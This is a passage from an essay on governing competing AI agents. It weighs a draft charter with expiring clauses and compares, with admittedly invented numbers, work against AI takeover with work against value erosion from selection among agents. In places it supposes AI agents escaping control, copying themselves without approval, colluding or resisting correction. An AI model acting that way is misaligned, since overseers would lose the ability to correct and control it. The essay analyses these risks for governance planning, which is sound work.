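| Agents need an approved budget to copy themselves | Revisable | Unapproved copies spread, or approvals become automatic |
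| Developers give agents a published set of starting values | Revisable | Agents all agree on contested moral questions, or resist correction |
| Humans hold all votes, and agents own no property | Expires after 20 years | Governments renew it without examining the agents' interests |
| Nobody may claim other star systems | Expires after 20 years, unless renewed | Parties stockpile probes to launch on the day it ends |

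Only three clauses are permanent, because a mistake in a permanent clause would be the hardest to correct. The clauses on votes, property and space expire because they cover the questions that MacAskill thinks people most clearly lack the wisdom to decide now. Permanently barring agents from owning anything could wrong an enormous number of digital minds, and permanently granting equal votes could give control to whoever copied themselves fastest.

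Expiry can also hurt the people a clause protects. Suppose votes follow wealth, and the spenders and reinvestors start with equal wealth and no levy between them. If the minimum share needed a majority vote to renew it after 20 years, the spenders would by then hold only about 45% of the votes and would need some reinvestors to vote with them. If the clause instead continued until three quarters voted to end it, the spenders could block its removal for about 120 years. So protections for the weaker side should last until a large majority ends them, and powers over the weaker side should lapse unless a large majority renews them. Agents without votes would at least benefit from the second rule.

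Years may also be the wrong unit. If a new generation of agents appears every week, more than 1,000 generations will pass in the twenty years before the first review. MacAskill suggests that a law could expire after a certain amount of computation. That would keep pace with the agents, but anyone who wanted a restriction to end could run useless calculations to reach that amount sooner. The drafters could instead set a date and let a fixed share of the parties call an earlier review.

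Some of the signs in the table are ambiguous. If nobody has proposed a change for decades, people may be afraid to speak, or the charter may work well. The parties could keep sealed copies of the first agents and ask them to judge how later ones behave. If the first agents were appalled, competition may have corrupted the later ones, or the later ones may have made the kind of moral progress that would have shocked most people in 1900. To tell which, the parties would have to ask the later agents for their reasons and check whether those reasons still made sense for an agent with nothing to gain from them.

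## Setting priorities when selection is one risk among several

Drafting a charter for AI agents takes people and money that could otherwise go to preventing an AI takeover or a pandemic. In *Introducing Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) compares work on helping humanity survive with work on making the future better if it does. He gives them roughly similar priority, because improving the future is a larger and more neglected problem but probably harder to make progress on. Long-run selection is only one of the things that could make the future worse if humanity survives, so his argument doesn't settle how much effort selection deserves.

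### An illustrative comparison of two programmes

All the numbers in this comparison are invented. Suppose a funder can pay for one of two programmes that cost the same. Programme A makes the most capable AI systems safer and lowers the chance of an AI takeover by 0.1 percentage points. If a takeover would destroy all of the future's value, this is worth 0.001 of that value. Programme B tries to stop competition among AI agents from eroding what people care about. Its gain is

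0.8 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.00016

where

- 0.8 is the chance that no takeover happens;
- 0.2 is the chance that competition then decides the future;
- 0.5 is the share of the future's value lost if it does;
- 0.01 is the share of that loss that the programme averts;
- 0.2 is the chance that the programme's effect persists.

Programme A is about six times as good as Programme B. But if Programme B averted 2% of the loss and its effect were certain to persist, it would gain 0.0016 and be the better choice. Nobody could confidently say which version of Programme B they were funding, because people forecast badly even a few decades ahead.

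The comparison also discounts only Programme B for the chance that its effect fades. Programme A's effect may fade too, since a takeover prevented this decade might happen in the next. If Programme A's effect also has a 20% chance of persisting, its gain falls to 0.0002, only a quarter more than Programme B's.

| Programme | 20% chance of persisting | 50% chance | Certain to persist |
|---|---|---|---|
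| A | 20 | 50 | 100 |
| B, averting 1% of the loss | 16 | 40 | 80 |
| B, averting 2% | 32 | 80 | 160 |
| B, averting 5% | 80 | 200 | 400 |

(The entries are hundred-thousandths of the future's value.)

If both effects are equally likely to persist, the discount cancels out, and Programme B is better whenever it averts more than 1.25% of the loss. Most of Programme A's original lead therefore came from assuming that its effects last longer. That assumption may be right if the danger of takeover is concentrated in a few years, because getting through them safely would permanently remove much of the risk. If the danger returns with every new generation of AI systems, Programme A mainly postpones the risk.

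The estimate of Programme A's gain is too high for another reason. The future it saves is worth only 0.9 on average, because there is a one in five chance that competition will destroy half its value. If AI systems that took over would build something worth 0.3, preventing a takeover gains 0.6 rather than 1, so the programme is worth 0.0006 even if its effect persists. The estimate for Programme B is just as sensitive to its inputs. If competition destroyed 5% of the future's value instead of 50%, the programme's gain would fall tenfold. Programme A also protects people alive today, so anyone who gives less weight to the distant future will favour it.

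Most organisations can split their budget between programmes. If each doubling of a programme's budget brings the gain calculated above, the best split is in proportion to those gains. Programme B then gets about 14% of the budget on the original figures, 44% if both programmes have a 20% chance of lasting, and 62% on the figures most favourable to it. Even a sceptic would spend something on selection under this rule, but only because it assumes that the first small projects are very productive. If no good projects exist yet, the right share could be zero.

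### Assadi's two cautions

Assadi warns that efforts to stop value erosion may achieve little and may raise other risks. He measures tractability by how much the best reasonable effort would reduce the probability of value erosion, compared with doing nothing. He expects this reduction to be small compared with what is possible for more acute risks. People who think leaders have little influence over history tend to see the most danger, but the same view should make them doubt their own ability to prevent it.

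This link can distort an estimate like the one for Programme B. Suppose two views of history are equally likely. If leaders' choices matter a lot, competition has a 5% chance of deciding the future, and a programme could avert 5% of the loss. If their choices matter little, the chance is 35%, but the programme could avert only 0.2%. Multiplying the averages, 20% and 2.6%, gives 0.52%. Multiplying within each view and then averaging gives the correct figure, 0.16%, which is less than a third as much.

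Assadi gives promoting a world government as an example of a risky effort, since such a government could become a permanent tyranny for the reasons Bostrom gives. Assadi also quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, who argued that stagnation could help such a regime survive, because a regime can avoid all change more easily than it can work out which changes threaten it. Assadi adds that encouraging coordination among several powers may be more promising.

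Programme B's gain is so small that a minor side effect could cancel it. On the original figures, the programme would do more harm than good if it raised the chance of a permanent and worthless tyranny by more than about one in 6,000. Programme A should be checked for side effects too. For example, a government might try to prevent a takeover by moving all advanced AI into one secure facility, which would make a coup easier.

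### Why aligning each model isn't enough

Developers still need to align individual models, however much weight they give to selection. A population of agents that ignored their instructions would be unlikely to protect anything people value. But good behaviour by each agent doesn't guarantee a good result overall. Hendrycks points out that in 2010 one US agency was promoting cheese while another urged Americans to eat less saturated fat. He also imagines a war in which commanders see a 10% chance of losing control of AI weapons but expect certain defeat if only the enemy uses them. Both sides may then take the risk, though both would be safer if neither did.

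*Institutional AI* (2026) argues that an error can spread through a group of language models as agents repeat and amplify it, until correcting individual agents no longer stabilizes the group. The mistaken account of the scoring that spread in the Hugging Face incident may be a small example.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) extends this reasoning to whole societies. Governments need citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which gives them a reason to keep citizens reasonably content. States that live on oil revenue depend less on their people and can ignore them more easily. If AI systems did most of the work, many governments could be in the same position, even if every system followed its instructions. Competition would drive the change, as in Hendrycks's scenario.

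One institution can't always correct another. For example, a government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. That would solve an economic problem, but citizens would depend on the state for money, and the state would no longer need their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as shifting the burden of alignment from the economy to the state.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled for a few decades, people might have time to notice what they had lost and recover some of it.

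A strategist who accepts even part of this argument should put more effort into four areas. Research on populations of agents could show when individually well-behaved systems produce bad results together. Verification matters more because nobody can enforce a rule on agents they can't see. The distribution of power matters because it determines who will still be able to object once competition has changed society. Space governance also matters more because, as MacAskill notes in his essay for Forethought, the Sun produces about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, so a country that captured much of it could outgrow its rivals without fighting them.

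### What different authors put first

Hendrycks recommends several imperfect layers of protection. Developers would start with better training objectives. For instance, an AI system might simulate a "moral parliament", in which delegates for different ethical theories bargain and vote, with votes weighted by how likely each theory is to be right. An artificial conscience within the system would block harmful actions, and inspection tools would check for deception. Governments would regulate AI, and cooperative AI systems would form an alliance, which Hendrycks calls an AI "Leviathan", against any system that tried to dominate. The alliance would fail if one system became stronger than all the others combined, and it would be disastrous if its members turned on humans.

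Kulveit and colleagues want to measure how much influence people are losing, limit AI's influence, strengthen human control, and learn how to align a whole society of people and machines. They expect limits to be mostly stopgaps, because the more people give up by obeying a limit, the stronger their incentive to evade it, and countries that limit AI may lose ground to those that don't.

Apart from preventing AI takeover and engineered pandemics, MacAskill's priorities in Forethought's *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* are preventing autocracy, governing the projects that build superintelligence, governing deep space, deciding what character AI should have, developing a system of AI rights, and improving AI tools for reasoning and coordination. In the longer essay for Forethought, he warns that he hasn't vetted his suggestions deeply and that some may do harm.

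These priorities overlap a good deal but differ on how much influence AI systems should have. MacAskill worries that people will give helpful, well-aligned AI too little say in major decisions, whereas Kulveit and colleagues worry that decisions will gradually pass to machines. Both could be right about different uses of AI. An AI adviser that explains the options to a minister may improve a decision, but if the minister can no longer understand or refuse the advice, the adviser is in effect making the decision.

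They also differ over rights. Hendrycks would avoid giving AI systems rights for several decades, and avoid building systems that can suffer, because early rights would limit people's power to decide which systems survive. MacAskill thinks rights could reduce an AI system's incentive to take over, and paying AI systems for their work could slow a dangerously fast expansion. But he too warns that granting too many rights too early could increase the risk of losing control. Governments could study the question now, as he suggests, without yet granting anything that would be hard to take back.

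Expert opinion gives some guidance on the nearer risks. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts about 24 AI risks over the five years to 2030. They counted an outcome as catastrophic if, for example, it killed more than a million people or cost more than $100 billion.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe without new measures | With practical, cost-effective measures |
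|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

"Competition" in this survey means a race that leads developers to release unsafe systems, not selection over centuries. A $100 billion loss is also tiny compared with the stakes in Programmes A and B. Still, the experts expected practical measures to reduce the danger from racing more than they would reduce the danger from concentrated power. Starting levels can't explain this difference. Saeri and colleagues caution that risks that start higher have more room to fall, but concentration of power started slightly higher than racing. But the margins of error are wide, and the experts may have imagined different measures.

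### Where the aims conflict

Slowing competition can concentrate power. MacAskill writes in an essay for Forethought that one way to slow an intelligence explosion is to give one country or coalition a large enough lead to pause without being overtaken. He acknowledges that this could produce a single, extremely powerful entity, so he would want power to be shared within the leading country or coalition.

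Countries could instead slow down together while remaining rivals. MacAskill suggests agreements on how many chips or power stations each may build in a year. Factories and power stations are fairly easy to see, and a country that broke its pledge one year would risk retaliation the next. He doubts that laws could slow improvements in software as easily. These limits would therefore work best against competitors whose growth depends on hardware and would do little to slow a small group that found a much better algorithm.

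Publishing a model's weights has the opposite effect, since it spreads power but ends control over copying. Letting outsiders use a model on the developer's servers spreads its benefits while keeping copies under control. It spreads less power than publication, though, because the developer can cut off any user.

A compromise would be to let several independent institutions hold the weights under strict security. Suppose each has a 1% chance per year of having them stolen. Over ten years, the chance of at least one theft is about 10% with one holder and 63% with ten. Having ten holders would make it much harder for one group to monopolise the model, but it would also make it much easier for an uncontrolled lineage to begin. Better security reduces both risks, but a strategist who mainly fears a coup should still accept more holders than one who mainly fears runaway copying.

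### Actions that pay on several views

Some actions are worth taking whether the main danger is an AI takeover, concentrated power or long-run selection, while others are worth taking only if the forecast about selection is right.

| Action | If takeover is the main danger | If concentrated power is | If long-run selection is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording which agents are running and what they inherited | Helps find escaped agents | Helps trace hidden loyalties, but could aid surveillance | Shows which traits are spreading |
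| Banning the release of self-replicating agents | Closes one route to takeover | Has little effect | Keeps reproduction under human control |
| Testing large groups of agents together | Can reveal collusion | Can reveal agents that secretly serve one person | Can show which variants win |
| Delaying claims in space | Has little effect | Stops one country from using space to dominate | Stops the fastest growers from claiming most of space |
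| Guaranteeing slower-growing values a share of resources | Has little effect | Requires a strong enforcer | Prevents their share from shrinking |
| Creating a world authority to control selection | Could halt reckless projects | Could make the danger much worse | Could prevent value erosion |

The first three actions should come early in almost any portfolio because they don't require predicting which values will win, and people would learn from them within a few years. The case for delaying claims in space depends on a forecast that settlement could come soon, but adding a clause to a treaty takes few resources. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, a critique, objects that a space treaty written now could be a mistake if superintelligence would later help people write a better one. A clause with an expiry date, like the one in the draft charter, largely avoids that problem.

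The last two actions are much harder to justify on present evidence. A guaranteed share of resources is worthwhile only if the values it protects would otherwise lose ground for a very long time. A world authority could help against reckless projects as well as selection, but creating one to prevent a loss that may never happen would seriously risk tyranny now. Permanently fixing the values of AI systems is also hard to justify, since it makes sense only if competition would otherwise do more damage than making today's moral mistakes permanent.

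### What a laboratory, a government and a funder could change

A laboratory could test populations of agents as well as single models. It might give several hundred agents realistic work and limited computing power, copy the ones that earned most, and track their honesty over many generations. If the agents became less honest even though each had passed safety tests individually, the laboratory would have found a problem that those tests missed. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls governing such groups "a pressing challenge". It also says that its guidance on agents doesn't yet cover retiring them, so a laboratory could decide for itself, before releasing an agent, how it would withdraw the agent, its memory files and any helpers it had started.

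The laboratory could also work more on its models' values. In the essay for Forethought, MacAskill argues that an AI system with some concern for humans might leave them a flourishing society on Earth even if it escaped control. This work would therefore help whether Programme A succeeds or fails. But a model that acts on its own moral judgement may be harder to correct, so the laboratory would have to keep testing whether it accepts correction.

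A government could start measuring human influence before much of it is lost. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the AI share of the economy, the amount AI systems spend without supervision, and the share of major company decisions they make. The government could decide in advance what level would trigger a review, because many people might depend on the existing arrangements by the time a measure reached that level. It could also buy military AI from several suppliers, as MacAskill recommends, so that no single company's flaws or hidden loyalties would affect the whole army.

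Governments can also make companies pay for harm their agents do to others. Saeri and colleagues list liability and compulsory insurance among the measures that could do this, but insurers first need to be able to price agents' failures. They may manage this for a single agent that loses a client's money, but they will find it much harder for a trait that does slight harm in each of millions of copies, so public regulators would have to keep watching for such traits.

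A funder can pay for work that no company profits from and no ministry has been asked to do. Space law is one example, because MacAskill thinks there are few experts to persuade and that most officials don't expect rapid settlement within 10 to 30 years. Moorhouse says in the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* that Forethought is running a research programme on space.

Research on the forecast may be worth even more. Suppose Programme B has a 10% chance of being the favourable version, worth 0.0016, and is otherwise worthless. Its expected gain is then 0.00016, as before, so a funder who must choose one programme will choose A. If a study could first establish whether B is the favourable version, the funder would switch to B one time in ten, raising the expected gain from 0.001 to 0.00106. Such a study would be worth buying if it cost less than about 5.7% of the budget,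 though a real study would be less conclusive and so worth less. Since persistence accounts for most of the gap between the two programmes, the funder could begin by paying historians to find out how long comparable treaties and technical standards continued to have an effect.
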